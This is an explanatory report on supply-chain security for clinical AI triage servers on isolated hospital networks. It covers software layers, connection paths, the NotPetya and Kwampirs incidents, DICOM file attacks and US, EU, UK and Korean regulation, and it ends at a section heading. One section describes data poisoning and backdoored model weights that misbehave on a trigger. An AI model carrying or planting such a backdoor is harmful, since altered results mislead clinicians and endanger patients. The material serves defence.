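# Supply-chain security for clinical AI software on hospital networks without internet exposure

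## What clinical AI software is made of and what "not internet-facing" means

Clinical AI software uses a trained model to support diagnosis, triage, documentation or treatment, whether or not the law treats it as a medical device. Some of it runs in a supplier's data centre and some on a server inside the hospital. A hospital that chooses a local server keeps its scans and records in the building, and often closes the server to the internet as well. These measures do not settle security, because hardly any of the software comes from the hospital. It has a supply chain, meaning the people, components, tools and delivery steps that produce the software and its updates, and a mistake or tampering anywhere in that chain can reach the server in software the hospital agreed to install. *Lessons learned from deploying imaging AI with the open PACS-AI platform* (Kadoury, Hussin and colleagues, 2026)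 describes a system that six Canadian hospitals have installed on their own machines, and warns that self-hosting does not remove anyone's privacy, cybersecurity or regulatory duties.

### One scan, from scanner to worklist

In an invented but ordinary case, a hospital has bought a chest CT triage tool, which looks for urgent findings, such as blood clots in the lung arteries, so that radiologists can read those scans sooner. The tool runs on a server in the hospital's own data centre, handles 200 studies a day and accepts no connections from the internet. The supplier maintains it through a VPN (an encrypted tunnel across the internet) and sends an update every quarter.

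The scanner saves each examination as a stack of cross-sectional images in the DICOM (Digital Imaging and Communications in Medicine) format. DICOM is also the protocol that imaging machines use to exchange files. It dates from 1993, and almost every radiology device uses it, according to the overview from the standard's publishers. Besides the image, a DICOM file contains a header that normally gives the patient's name, the date and the type of scan.

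The study goes from the scanner to the PACS (picture archiving and communication system), the hospital's image archive. In the IEEE description, a PACS takes in studies, files them in a database by patient and study, and returns them to workstations on request. An AI server can either receive its copy from the PACS or query the PACS and fetch it. In *Research-based clinical deployment of artificial intelligence algorithm for prostate MRI* (Harmon, Tetreault and colleagues, 2025), a radiologist at the US National Institutes of Health pushed selected images from the PACS to a named destination. The PACS-AI platform instead queries the archive, usually every 60 seconds, and fetches whatever matches its rules. In the example, the archive forwards every new chest CT automatically.

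The server then checks that it has received the right kind of scan. Kadoury and colleagues counted 607 jobs at the Montreal Heart Institute over about six weeks in 2026. Of these, 92 failed, all because the study contained no images of the type the model needed. If the scan passes, the model computes a score, and if the score is above a set threshold, the server writes a priority flag back to the PACS. The study then moves up the worklist, the queue from which radiologists take their next case. A radiologist reads the full scan whether or not it is flagged.

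Real products work much like this. In a March 2024 summary for the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the French company Avicenna.AI describes CINA-iPE, which searches CT scans for unsuspected lung clots. The software runs on an off-the-shelf server and took 1.5 minutes on average to produce a notification in a test on 381 cases.

### The layers of the server

The hospital buys one product, but that product is a stack of components from different makers. The NIH prostate server was built the same way as the example. It was a Linux machine with two NVIDIA graphics cards inside the radiology department's firewall, and it ran a container built with MONAI, a set of open-source tools for medical imaging AI. *Current State of Community-Driven Radiological AI Deployment in Medical Imaging* describes the group behind MONAI as a community of researchers, clinicians and imaging informatics professionals.

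| Layer | What it does | Who makes it | How it reaches the hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Application | Receives studies, runs the model, writes the flag | The supplier | In the supplier's installation package and quarterly updates |
| Model file | Holds the learned numbers (weights) that turn a scan into a score | The supplier, often starting from a model that somebody else published | In the same package |
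| Medical imaging library (MONAI) | Prepares scans for the model | An open-source community | The supplier downloads it and packs it into the container |
| Machine-learning framework (PyTorch) | Carries out the model's arithmetic | An open-source project that began at Meta | The supplier downloads it and packs it into the container |
| Container (a Docker image) | Bundles the layers above with whatever else they need | The supplier, on top of a base image from another organisation | As one large file from the supplier |
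| Operating system (Linux) | Runs the container and controls disk, memory and network | A distributor such as Red Hat or Canonical, using code from many outside developers | Hospital IT or the supplier installs it, depending on the contract |
| Graphics driver | Lets the software use the graphics card | NVIDIA | Whoever looks after the operating system installs it |

A supplier's container includes only part of the software needed to run a clinical AI model. *MHub.ai* (2026), which describes a public collection of imaging models, gives a typical recipe: start from a base image, install the dependencies (components that another component needs in order to run), add the source code, and download the weights. The graphics driver is deliberately left out of the image because it has to match the hardware. *RadDeploy*, a framework for radiotherapy departments, likewise requires the Docker engine,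 NVIDIA's driver and NVIDIA's container toolkit on the host machine. A new container from the supplier each quarter therefore doesn't update the host's operating system or driver. With local deployment, the institution has to update those itself, as *Clinical AI in Radiology* points out.

The table also oversimplifies the product by listing only one model file. CINA-iPE uses a main model to find clots and other models to locate the aorta and the main pulmonary artery. The NIH pipeline uses one model to outline the prostate and an ensemble of five for lesions. Each model is a separate set of weights with its own history.

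*The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (Cesarano and Monperrus, 2026) measured a reference stack of 48 open-source projects. These projects declared 4,664 direct dependencies, which pulled in others for a total of 11,508 packages. Dependencies added nearly four lines of code for every line in the projects themselves. The stack includes tools for data collection, training and language models, so a CT triage server will hold much less software, but the proportion carries over. Most of the code on such a server is code that nobody at the supplier or the hospital deliberately chose.

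The lowest layers affect results as well as security. Cesarano and Monperrus note that a driver update can change how the graphics card does arithmetic, and therefore change the model's output. On the example server, a scan close to the threshold could in principle gain or lose its flag after a routine driver patch.

### Four degrees of connection

"Not internet-facing" means that a system cannot receive connections started from the internet. The phrase doesn't specify whether the system can start its own connections or who can reach it from inside the hospital, so people use it for very different arrangements.

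An internet-facing system accepts connections from anywhere, as a patient portal does. Cloud triage services are usually internet-facing too, because they have to accept traffic from outside their own network, normally over the internet. Aidoc's BriefCase-Triage, for example, runs on a Linux server in the cloud, according to its July 2024 FDA summary. Software at the hospital removes identifying details from each scan and uploads it, and a notification comes back after 26 seconds on average.

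A system can also refuse every incoming connection and still make outgoing ones, as the example tool does. The hospital's side opens the VPN tunnel to the supplier, and traffic then runs both ways, so an engineer at the supplier can log in, copy files and restart programs. Someone probing the hospital's public addresses would not find the server, but while the tunnel is open, the server is in effect attached to the supplier's office network.

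A stricter arrangement isolates the server within the hospital network, so other hospital machines can reach it but it has no route to the outside. *Secure On-Premise Deployment of Open-Weights Large Language Models in Radiology* (Nowak, Laß and colleagues, 2026) describes a language-model service that University Hospital Bonn runs this way. An entry zone accepts traffic only from the hospital's intranet. The application and the model sit in an internal network with no gateway. A separate, optional exit zone permits connections only to fixed private addresses, such as the staff login directory. Automated tests check that public websites can't be reached from inside the containers, and the containers shut down if a forbidden outbound connection becomes possible. Monitoring recorded no external connection during a one-week pilot with 22 radiologists.

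Even so, the Bonn team does not regard local hosting as protection against a compromised supply chain. The server runs a published model and several open-source programs, all from outside the hospital. The team's list of threats includes malicious code in the model's files and malware in a dependency or container image, and the main defences it gives for both are isolation, firewalling and monitoring. These keep stolen data from leaving the hospital, but they don't protect against a model that gives wrong answers, because wrong answers can cause harm without any data leaving.

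An air-gapped system has no network connection to outside systems, so data and software enter only on physical media. Few triage tools could work this way, because either the PACS and the scanners would have to be behind the same gap, or someone would have to carry 200 studies a day across on disks. The quarterly update would still have the same contents, but it would arrive on a USB drive.

### Three kinds of supply-chain problem

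A vulnerability is an unintended flaw that an attacker can exploit. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (Smith and Ingram, 2025) describes one in LangChain, a popular library for connecting language models to other software. An attacker could make one of its functions, meant for arithmetic, run arbitrary code. Once such a flaw becomes known, it usually gets a CVE, a public identifier (here CVE-2023-29374) that lets users of the library look it up.

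A malicious component contains harmful code that somebody added on purpose. In late 2022, attackers uploaded a package called torchtriton to the main public index of Python software. It had the same name as a genuine dependency of PyTorch's nightly test version, and the installation tool gave priority to the public index, so people who installed that version received the attackers' package. It collected usernames, network addresses and files from the machine and sent them out. Some model file formats can also carry code that runs when the file is loaded, so a model file can be malicious even if its weights are good.

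The remaining problem is altered weights, which make the model give wrong answers even though the software runs exactly as written. An attacker can alter them by tampering with the training data, which is called data poisoning, or by changing the numbers directly in the finished file. The altered model may perform worse on all inputs, or it may contain a backdoor, behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger. Smith and Ingram reproduce the standard demonstration, a road-sign model that reads a stop sign as a speed limit when a small yellow square is stuck on it. A CT equivalent would flag clots normally except on scans with a particular mark in one corner. Cesarano and Monperrus explain that this is harder to catch than bad code because nobody can infer a model's behaviour from looking at its weights, whereas a person can read a program and work out what it does.

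### Hashes, signatures and component lists

Three basic tools recur in every defence against these problems.

A hash is a short fingerprint that a program computes from a file's contents. The common SHA-256 method produces 64 characters whatever the file's size, and changing a single bit of the file gives a completely different result. If the hash of the model file on the server matches the one the supplier published, the two files are the same. This check is only as trustworthy as the channel that delivered the supplier's hash, and it doesn't show how the supplier made the file. For ordinary software, an outsider can sometimes rebuild the program from source and compare hashes. Training does not repeat exactly, so outsiders can't do this for a model, as Cesarano and Monperrus point out.

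To create a digital signature, the supplier signs a file's hash with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can then confirm that the key's holder approved the file and that it has not changed since. A valid signature does not prove that the file is safe, because if attackers get into the system that builds the software, that system may sign their code too. Cesarano and Monperrus report that this happened to LiteLLM, another library for working with language models, in early 2026.

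An SBOM, or software bill of materials, is a machine-readable list of the components in a piece of software, normally with their versions. A hospital that has one can find out in minutes whether a newly announced flaw affects the triage server, instead of having to ask the supplier and wait. An AI bill of materials adds the models and their origins, training data and settings. Such lists are hard to complete because a container can inherit from several earlier images, and no single file lists everything inside it.

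### What is at stake for patients

The harm specific to AI is wrong results, which can be hard to tell apart from the software's ordinary errors. In Avicenna.AI's test, CINA-iPE found 87.8% of clots and correctly passed 92.0% of clot-free scans. If the example tool performs equally well and 4 of its 200 daily scans show a clot, it will miss about one clot every two days and raise about 16 false alarms a day, even when it is working normally. Radiologists would find it hard to notice that a model had been altered to miss twice as many. Product design limits the damage somewhat. For example, Annalise Enterprise, a chest X-ray triage tool, never lowers a study's existing priority, according to its FDA (2025) file. But a scan with a missed clot still waits behind every flagged scan, and Smith and Ingram list flooding a system with false positives as a possible aim of an attacker.

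Losing the service sends the department back to its old reading order. How much this delays the reading of urgent scans depends on the site. *Agentic artificial intelligence in radiology workflow* cites a review of 38 studies in which AI triage cut turnaround by an average of 12.3 minutes for lung clots and 4.3 minutes for bleeding in the skull. *Artificial Intelligence Across the Radiology Workflow* cites one hospital deployment in which the median time to detect such bleeding fell from 512 minutes to 19. An outage would be more harmful in a department that relies on gains as large as the second, particularly if it has cut back on other ways of spotting urgent scans.

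At 200 studies a day, the server handles about 73,000 patient records a year, most with a name attached. If it keeps local copies for a month, it holds 6,000 at any time. Device regulation may not treat the theft of these records as a safety matter. Jung and Son (2026), in *Regulatory Approaches to Cybersecurity Risk Management for AI-Enabled Medical Device Software*, found that Korean, US and European rules all aim to protect confidentiality, integrity and availability, but that safety reporting mostly starts only when a patient comes to harm.

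The server also gives an intruder a way into other systems. The PACS already answers its requests and accepts what it writes, so an intruder who controls the triage tool may be able to pull other patients' studies or move on to the archive itself. Passwords and keys stored on the server give access to more systems, and the attackers behind the LiteLLM release went after these credentials. If ransomware spreads from the server to the PACS, the hospital loses access to its images as well as its triage flags.

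## Mapping the routes into an isolated system

The example server accepts no connections from the internet, but an engineer in another city can log in to it, and a scan that arrived on a CD from another hospital can end up in its memory. To secure the server, the hospital needs a list of every way data or software gets in or out, including on devices and media that people carry. The network diagram is a reasonable place to start, but it shows the intended design and usually leaves out laptops and USB sticks.

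### Drawing the map

The map starts with the server in the middle of a page and a line to everything that can send it data, change its software or receive something from it. Firewall rules and the supplier's manual show some of these connections. Manuals can be incomplete, and the FDA warns in *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026) that users may miss a source of risk if the manufacturer does not disclose every communication interface. It is worth asking the engineers who service the tool and the radiology staff who import outside scans what they do in practice. Recording the server's connections fills some of the remaining gaps if the recording runs for a full quarter, since one week would probably miss the quarterly update.

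Each line then needs to show who opens the connection, what moves in each direction, which account or key it requires, and when it can be used. A firewall log alone can mislead because it lists the VPN tunnel as an outgoing connection, even though the supplier's commands and files come in through it.

Finally, each line should go back at least one more step, to whatever feeds the machine at the other end. The archive gets some of its scans from other hospitals. An internal software mirror (a hospital server that stores copies of software packages for other machines to install) gets them from public indexes. For the example, the map looks like this:

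| Path | What crosses it | What lies behind it | How to test it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier VPN | Commands and files in; logs, and possibly scans, out | The supplier's office network and everyone who can log in to it | Open the tunnel and have the engineer try to reach the PACS and a ward PC |
| Service laptop | Diagnostic tools in; logs out | Every other site where the engineer has plugged it in | Connect a clean hospital laptop to the same port and note which machines answer |
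| Update files | A new container each quarter | The supplier's build systems and other people's code | Follow one real update from release to installation, noting every machine that holds it and comparing hashes at both ends |
| USB media | Files in either direction | Whichever computer last wrote to the stick | Insert a stick with a harmless text file and see whether the server reads it and whether anyone gets an alert |
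| Internal software mirror | Operating system patches in; requests out | Public package indexes | Request a package that nobody has approved and see whether it arrives |
| Images from other hospitals | Scans in, through the PACS | The other hospital's network, or a CD | Import a dummy study for an invented patient and see whether it reaches the server without anyone's approval |
| Neighbouring machines | Scans, flags, logins, backups and shared folders, both ways | Staff email and web browsing | Try to connect from a ward PC, a reception desk and the guest Wi-Fi |

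The hospital needs a new map whenever it changes a supplier, moves the server or joins its network to another hospital's.

### Testing the paths

In most of these tests, the tester tries something that should fail. If the engineer's connection to the PACS succeeds, the tunnel allows more access than the diagram shows, even if the firewall rules appear to block it. If the mirror delivers an unapproved package, it probably fetches software from the internet on demand, which gives the server an indirect route to the outside.

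*Is That Really My X-Ray?* (Yaben, Elzer and colleagues, 2026) scanned the internet using a harmless test of imaging links that works equally well inside a hospital. The tester opens a DICOM connection with an association request, which gives the caller's name and the name of the system it wants to reach. If that system accepts, the tester can send a C-ECHO, a command that only checks whether the system responds. Any valid reply, even a refusal, shows that the service is reachable. Acceptance without credentials shows that the service doesn't verify who is calling. A successful C-ECHO suggests, but doesn't prove, that the service would also obey commands to search for and retrieve scans. The study stopped at the C-ECHO, so it never touched patient data, and a hospital tester can do the same.

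The names in the request, called AE titles, need a separate check. Some archives accept connections only from listed titles, but the caller supplies its own title in plain text and can use one that belongs to another system. Yaben and colleagues therefore treat AE titles as a routing mechanism, not as authentication. If a ward PC can reach the archive by giving the triage server's title, the list does not prevent unauthorized access.

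*Hospital security compromised by social engineering and poor network practices* (SC Media, 2026) describes the experience of Dahvid Schloss, who breaks into organisations to test their security. He found that MRI machines and other critical devices were often on the same network as guest Wi-Fi, and that patient data crossed it unencrypted. One tester's experience doesn't show how common the problem is, but a hospital can test its own network from the guest Wi-Fi in a few minutes.

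Outgoing paths need the same treatment. Somebody should log in to the triage server and try to open a public website, look up a public domain name, and reach the internet through the VPN tunnel. The Bonn language-model service automates part of this, which is better than a yearly manual test because a firewall change can open a route at any time. The supplier and the PACS administrator should agree on when to test, since some older medical equipment reacts badly to unexpected traffic.

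### Heritage Valley, June 2017

Heritage Valley Health System in Pennsylvania used dictation software from Nuance, and a trusted VPN connected its network to Nuance's. On 27 June 2017, the NotPetya malware, which the Russian military had aimed at Ukraine, entered Heritage Valley's network through this VPN.

NotPetya began as a supply-chain attack. According to a U.S. Department of Justice indictment, the attackers gained access to the code of M.E.Doc, a Ukrainian accounting program, and tampered with its update files on 14 April, 15 May and 21 June. The April update only collected the tax-style identification numbers of the companies that installed it. The destruction began on 27 June, when the attackers rerouted traffic from M.E.Doc's update server to their own machine for a little over three hours, starting at 12:14 p.m. Moscow time. A customer who monitored the June update for a few days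 after installing it would have seen no damage.

That was 5:14 a.m. in Pennsylvania. The first Heritage Valley computer was infected at about 7:23 a.m. through a connection to another organisation's infected network. The indictment doesn't name that organisation. Fierce Healthcare's *Judge throws out Heritage Valley Health System's lawsuit against Nuance* reports a forensic finding, cited in Heritage Valley's unsuccessful suit, that the malware came through the Nuance VPN. NotPetya then stole users' credentials from the first computer and used them to log in to other computers.

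Over the next several hours, the malware encrypted hard drives and locked workstations across two hospitals, 60 physician offices and 18 community facilities. Staff could not open patient histories or earlier laboratory results, so they had to repeat tests before operations. The systems for radiology, cardiology, nuclear medicine and surgery were out for about a week, and some administrative systems for almost a month. Heritage Valley spent more than $2 million on the response and recovery. It announced on 3 July that its systems were back, but Nuance was still reporting disruption two days later, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Cyber Attack Update* (2018).

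NotPetya did more damage to Nuance, the supplier, than to its customer Heritage Valley. The HIPAA Journal's *Federal Judge Dismisses Heritage Valley Health System NotPetya Lawsuit Against Nuance Communications* puts the damage at Nuance at 14,800 servers and 26,000 workstations. It also argues that Nuance could not have been infected if it had installed a Windows patch that Microsoft had released more than three months earlier. This seems too strong, because the patch closed the flaw that let NotPetya enter machines without a password, but the malware also used stolen passwords, as it did at Heritage Valley, and those work even on fully patched computers.

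Nuance's connections apparently led to at least one other hospital. Princeton Community Hospital in West Virginia alleged that malware arrived the same day through Nuance's system, by way of a "continuously open tunnel", and claimed about $6.8 million in damages (*Princeton Community Hospital v. Nuance*, U.S. District Court for the Southern District of West Virginia, 2020).

The example server runs Linux, and NotPetya attacked Windows, so the server would probably have survived. The Windows machines around it would have been at risk if the supplier's tunnel reached them. The diagram would not have helped much, because Heritage Valley's VPN was a legitimate connection to a known company. The hospital would have had to ask which of its machines Nuance's network could reach and what else that network was connected to.

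### Kwampirs and infected products

NotPetya was obvious within hours, but Kwampirs, a remote-access program that intruders used to explore networks quietly, stayed on victims' networks for between three months and three years. The FBI's *Kwampirs Malware Employed in Ongoing Cyber Supply Chain Campaign Targeting Global Industries* (2020) assessed that its operators had entered a large number of hospitals worldwide through suppliers' software and hardware products. These included products for managing hospitals' industrial control systems, the computers that run physical equipment.

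According to the notice, the operators first established a broad presence on a network, then downloaded further modules to selected machines, including domain controllers (the servers that manage staff logins) and servers that held software source code. Every day, the malware contacted addresses written into its code. The FBI had not seen it destroy data, although parts of its code resembled the data-wiping malware Shamoon.

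Several of the entry routes the FBI described belong on a hospital's map. Suppliers installed already infected devices on customers' networks. Companies that developed software together passed the malware to one another through shared resources. After mergers, infections spread to the acquiring companies once somebody connected the two networks. The malware's operators also targeted makers of networked office scanners and copiers, because these machines often had privileged access to the customer's network. A hospital's scanners and copiers may therefore matter as much to the triage server's security as any medical device.

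The notice is weaker evidence than the record on Heritage Valley because it gives an intelligence judgement and names no hospital or supplier. The security company Symantec had earlier attributed Kwampirs to a group it called Orangeworm, and saw only a small set of victims in 2016 and 2017, nearly 40% of them in healthcare. That count covers only what Symantec's own products could detect, so it does not contradict the FBI's. Symantec's *New Orangeworm attack group targets the healthcare sector* reports that Kwampirs was found on computers with software for controlling X-ray and MRI machines, and that it spread by copying itself to shared network folders. It inserted a random string into each copy, which changed the file's hash, so a list of known bad hashes could not catch it. Checking files against the supplier's list of good hashes would still have exposed an unfamiliar program.

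### What isolation prevents

Imaging servers exposed to the internet are easy to find, and keeping the triage server off the internet removes it from that group. In January 2026, Yaben and colleagues scanned the whole IPv4 internet three times on five ports commonly used for DICOM. They filtered out about 39% of the systems that appeared to be DICOM servers as decoys or other false readings. Of the 4,021 that remained, 3,979 accepted a DICOM connection without credentials or encryption. Among the servers that accepted, 1,551 ran software with known, remotely exploitable flaws, and about half of the exposed services showed no sign of maintenance over five months. Huq and Alves's *A Hidden Vulnerability in Healthcare* reports a similar total, 3,627, from the search engine Shodan, and only 0.14% of those used the protocol's security features.

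Anyone with a scanner can attack machines exposed to the internet, whereas an attacker targeting the triage server must first go through a supplier, a file or another hospital computer. This gives the hospital more time to respond when a new flaw becomes public. Blocking outgoing traffic also helps because many attacks need a connection back to the attacker. The table separates these from attacks that work without one.

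| Attack | Needs a way out? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Theft of records | Yes | The data has to leave, whether through the VPN, another hospital machine or a USB stick |
| Remote control | Yes | The intruder has to receive information and send commands, as Kwampirs' operators did |
| Encryption of files | No | Malware can carry its own instructions, and NotPetya spread through Heritage Valley by itself |
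| Sabotage | No | A program can delete data or stop a service at a preset time |
| Altered results | No | Somebody changes the model or the images once, and the wrong answers follow inside the hospital |
| Faulty update | No | The supplier makes a mistake and the hospital installs it |

Blocking outgoing traffic would have prevented Kwampirs's operators from downloading new modules or collecting what the malware found, and the malware's failed daily attempts to connect would have appeared in the firewall log. Kwampirs could still have copied itself between shared folders. The same block would have made little difference to NotPetya once the first Heritage Valley computer was infected.

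Some attacks belong in two rows. According to DHInsights' *How attackers weaponize DICOM files to breach health systems* (2026), a January 2025 ransomware attack on SimonMed Imaging, which runs more than 170 US facilities, came through a vendor and exposed the data of over 1.2 million people. In such a case, blocking outgoing traffic can stop the theft but still leave the hospital with encrypted machines.

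The row on altered results is based on demonstrations. *Measuring Healthcare Data Leaks and Security Flaws at Internet Scale* (2026) summarises two. In 2018 Dameff and colleagues built a tool that could intercept and change HL7 messages, the format hospital systems use to exchange orders and results. In 2019 Mirsky and colleagues added signs of lung cancer to some medical images and removed them from others. Such changes would mislead both the triage tool and the radiologist, since they read the same scan.

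### Malicious content in image files

Even with the tunnel closed and the USB ports disabled, the server has to open about 200 studies a day, some of which may come from other hospitals. A DICOM file can carry harmful content in two ways.

An attacker can make the computer recognise a DICOM image file as a program too, by using the 128-byte preamble at the start of the file. The standard leaves these bytes free so that other kinds of software can process the same file, as DICOM (2019) explained. Ortiz demonstrated the attack for Windows in 2019 with an image that still opened normally, and Praetorian's *ELFDICOM* (2025) extended it to Linux, which the example server runs. The public vulnerability record, GCVE's *CVE-2019-11687* (2019), still listed the flaw as present in current implementations after an update in June 2026.

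Such a file does nothing while software treats it as an image; something else has to run it. *On the Abuse and Detection of Polyglot Files* (2024) therefore describes a second stage to the attack, and *DICOM Standard in Medical Devices*, an alert from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, rates the flaw as requiring local access. The format is better suited to moving and hiding malware than to breaking in. It hides malware fairly well. *Incorporating S.P.I.C.Y. DICOM Polyglot Threats into Cyber Warfare Exercises*, by Hetzel, Palmer and colleagues, reports large inconsistencies in whether mainstream security tools detected a test file of this kind. Evidence of real use is much thinner. DHInsights reports that attackers are hiding malware in DICOM files, but it relies largely on a company that sells a tool to scan for it, and the SimonMed breach it mentions did not involve such a file.

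The other kind of malicious file exploits an error in the software that reads it, so nobody has to run it. In April 2026 the CERT Coordination Center's *Multiple Heap Buffer Overflows in Orthanc DICOM Server* described nine flaws in Orthanc, a widely used open-source image server. Several arise when Orthanc relies on the dimensions stated in a file without checking them, sets aside too little memory and writes past the end of it. This can crash the server and might, under some conditions, let the attacker run code. Orthanc could also store some malicious files and trigger the flaw again during later processing. Version 1.12.11 fixes all nine flaws.

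This is the more serious of the two for the triage server, because the PACS forwards every new chest CT automatically. A malicious file on a patient's CD could pass from the import desk to the archive and on to the server's decoding library without any user opening it. Keeping that library current helps but is not always enough. Yaben and colleagues found 420 exposed systems running the then-latest version of DCMTK, a common DICOM toolkit, which turned out to have a flaw that let attackers run code remotely.

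The import desk is a good place for checks. CISA's alert advises scanning removable media before they enter a medical network. The hospital could also overwrite the preamble of incoming CT files there, which stops them from running as programs. It should not do this to every DICOM file, because some digital pathology slides legitimately use the preamble to double as TIFF images.

### Assuming that the network is hostile

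The FDA's nonbinding guidance calls hospital networks "inherently hostile" and recommends that manufacturers assume an adversary controls the network and can alter, drop and replay packets. In a footnote, it also recommends planning for the least secure network configuration they can expect. A supplier that follows this advice can't answer a security question by saying that the hospital will keep the server isolated.

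Good data on how often attackers cross internal hospital networks would help to judge the assumption that these networks are hostile, but the large 2026 counts cover only servers visible from the internet. In October 2026, an incident led the University of New Mexico Health System to turn away ambulances and cancel appointments at more than 30 clinics (SecurityWeek, *Cybersecurity Issue Forces a Major New Mexico Hospital to Divert Patients*, 2026), but an outage alone reveals little about how an attack spread. The assumption rests instead on cases like Heritage Valley, where one infected computer was enough, and on the consequences of being wrong. A supplier that wrongly trusts the network leaves every message open to change, which is worse than the unnecessary encryption it would add by wrongly assuming the network is hostile.

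An adversary who can alter packets on the link between the PACS and the triage server could change a flag from urgent to routine, or change the scan itself. The usual defence is TLS, the encryption that secure websites use, with a certificate at each end so that both systems prove their identity. The DICOM standard supports TLS but does not require it, and it lets servers ignore a caller's credentials altogether. The Medical Imaging & Technology Alliance, which maintains the standard, argues that the companies and hospitals that deploy DICOM are responsible for using TLS.

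Encryption cannot stop an adversary from dropping packets. A scan that never reaches the server gets no flag, and on a simple worklist it looks the same as a scan the model found unremarkable. The archive and the server should therefore compare counts. If the archive forwarded 200 studies and the server returned 197 results, the worklist should mark the other three as unprocessed, and someone should find out why.

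Replaying means resending an old message, such as yesterday's result for a patient who has had a new scan today. TLS blocks this on a protected connection. As a second check, each result should carry the unique identifier of its study, so that the PACS can reject a result that doesn't match.

These measures protect messages only when neither machine is compromised. An intruder who controls the PACS can use its valid certificate to send a malicious file over an encrypted connection. The triage server therefore has to treat every incoming scan as potentially harmful, even those from the hospital's own PACS, and the PACS has to treat anything the triage server writes back the same way.

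## Setting requirements for the supplier before purchase

Only the supplier can build most of the defences an isolated server needs, such as encrypted links to the archive, a patched image decoder and signed updates. A hospital has the most influence over these before it signs the contract. Device law already requires some of them, so it helps to know which ones the hospital has to negotiate for itself.

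### Whether the tool is a cyber device

Since March 2023, section 524B of the US Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act has set security duties for "cyber devices". The definition has three parts:

1. The device "includes software validated, installed, or authorized by the sponsor" (the company that applies to sell it), whether that software is the whole device or part of it.
2. The device "has the ability to connect to the internet".
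3. The device has technological characteristics, also approved by the sponsor, "that could be vulnerable to cybersecurity threats".

Under the FDA's February 2026 guidance, a tool on a closed server can meet the second condition, though a supplier might argue otherwise. The guidance counts any device that can connect "whether intentionally or unintentionally, through any means", and its examples include Wi-Fi, Bluetooth, and Ethernet, serial and USB ports. A USB port is enough even if engineers use it only briefly for servicing. The FDA reasons that if a device can connect, somebody may connect it, whatever the manufacturer intended. It cites WannaCry, the 2017 ransomware that reached medical devices in hospitals.

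McCarty (2025), in *FDA retains non-statutory definition of cyber device in final guidance*, reads the statute more narrowly, writing of the previous edition that the statute would seem to exempt device software without connectivity. The objection has some force, because Congress made the internet connection a separate condition, which excludes very little if almost any port satisfies it. But the statute refers to the ability to connect, which a device with an Ethernet port has even when nothing is plugged in. A USB port is a harder case, since it usually needs another machine to reach the internet. The dispute matters mainly for air-gapped products. The example tool is a cyber device on either reading, because the supplier services it over the internet.

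Timing is more likely to leave a hospital without protection. The duties apply when a company submits a marketing application, either for a new device or for a change big enough to need one. A tool the FDA cleared in 2021 that has had only minor updates since may never have had a section 524B review. The hospital should therefore ask when the company made its latest submission and which version it covered.

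### Legal duties and FDA recommendations

The manufacturer of a cyber device must give the FDA a plan for finding and fixing vulnerabilities after the product goes on sale, including a procedure for coordinated disclosure (taking vulnerability reports from outside researchers and telling users about them). It must also maintain processes that give reasonable assurance that the device and related systems are secure. The FDA takes "related systems" to include the manufacturer's update servers and connections to hospital networks, so this duty covers the VPN in the example.

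The law requires manufacturers to fix known "unacceptable" vulnerabilities on a regular cycle, which they must justify, and to fix critical vulnerabilities that could cause uncontrolled risks as soon as possible, outside that cycle. It doesn't set a number of days for either. Quarterly updates may be reasonable for the first group, but the supplier also needs a way to deliver critical patches between them.

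Much of the rest of the FDA's guidance consists of recommendations, which the FDA marks with the word "should". Jung and Son found that companies in the US, the EU and Korea have to follow such guidance in practice to get a product authorised. That puts pressure on the manufacturer during review but gives the hospital nothing to enforce later. For example, the law requires the manufacturer to give an SBOM to the regulator, but the guidance only recommends giving one to the hospital.

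| Subject | Section 524B requires | The FDA recommends | The contract should add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patches | A regular cycle, and faster fixes for critical flaws | A timeline with reasons for its length | A number of days for each kind of flaw |
| Component list | An SBOM for the FDA | A machine-readable SBOM that users can get at any time | A new SBOM with every update |
| Security testing | Processes that give reasonable assurance | Penetration tests, with a statement of how independent the testers are, and regular retesting | The original report and dates for the fixes |
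| Connections | No specific list | A list of ports, with directions and approved destinations | No new connection without the hospital's consent |
| End of support | No specific date | The date, if known, and a process for handing over the risk | A minimum support period and advance notice |

### The EU, the UK and Korea

The EU Medical Device Regulation includes cybersecurity in its general safety requirements, which are set out in Annex I. Section 17.2 requires manufacturers to develop software according to the state of the art, including in information security. Section 17.4 requires them to state the minimum hardware, network and security measures the software needs. A buyer should ask for these minimum requirements early, because they show what the manufacturer assumes about the hospital's network. Guidance from the Medical Device Coordination Group, which represents national authorities,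 explains how to meet the Annex I requirements.

Jung and Son see a weakness in this approach, which all three jurisdictions share. Manufacturers assess security through a process designed to assess the risk of patient injury, so a threat that seems unlikely to injure anyone may get little attention before approval. A flaw that lets an intruder move from the triage server to the PACS could be neglected for this reason.

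Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. It mentions poisoned training data and tampering with pre-trained components among the threats to address. AI medical devices that need an outside assessment count as high-risk, and this normally includes CT triage tools. The Act as adopted in 2024 set 2 August 2027 as the start date for AI in regulated products, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay to as late as August 2028. A hospital should check which date is in force when it buys. It can also write the substance of Article 15 into the contract, so that the supplier is bound by it from the day of signature.

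The NIS2 Directive, through national law, requires most medium-sized and large healthcare providers to manage the security of their supply chains, including their relationships with direct suppliers. They must also send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours of learning of a significant incident. A hospital can't report an incident it doesn't know about, so it needs the supplier to report intrusions promptly.

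The UK's Medical Devices Regulations 2002 are based on older EU directives that had little on cybersecurity, and NHS buyers rely more on procurement criteria. The Digital Technology Assessment Criteria cover clinical safety, data protection, technical security, interoperability and usability. Two clinical safety standards also apply, DCB0129 to the manufacturer and DCB0160 to the organisation that deploys the software. Both require a safety case, a documented argument that the product is safe enough to use. Buyers of a triage tool can ask whether the safety case considers deliberately altered results as well as ordinary errors.

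Korea has the broadest reporting duty of the three jurisdictions that Jung and Son compared. Manufacturers must report electronic intrusions to the Ministry of Food and Drug Safety, healthcare providers and users. A notice from April 2025 also requires an SBOM, a vulnerability management plan, and records of technical measures such as file validation and key management. Before approval, a manufacturer must justify any item it omits from the ministry's security checklist. In the US and the EU, device-specific rules require manufacturers to report only cyber incidents that meet the patient-harm test, so a hospital there has to secure broader reporting by contract.

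### The role of IEC 81001-5-1

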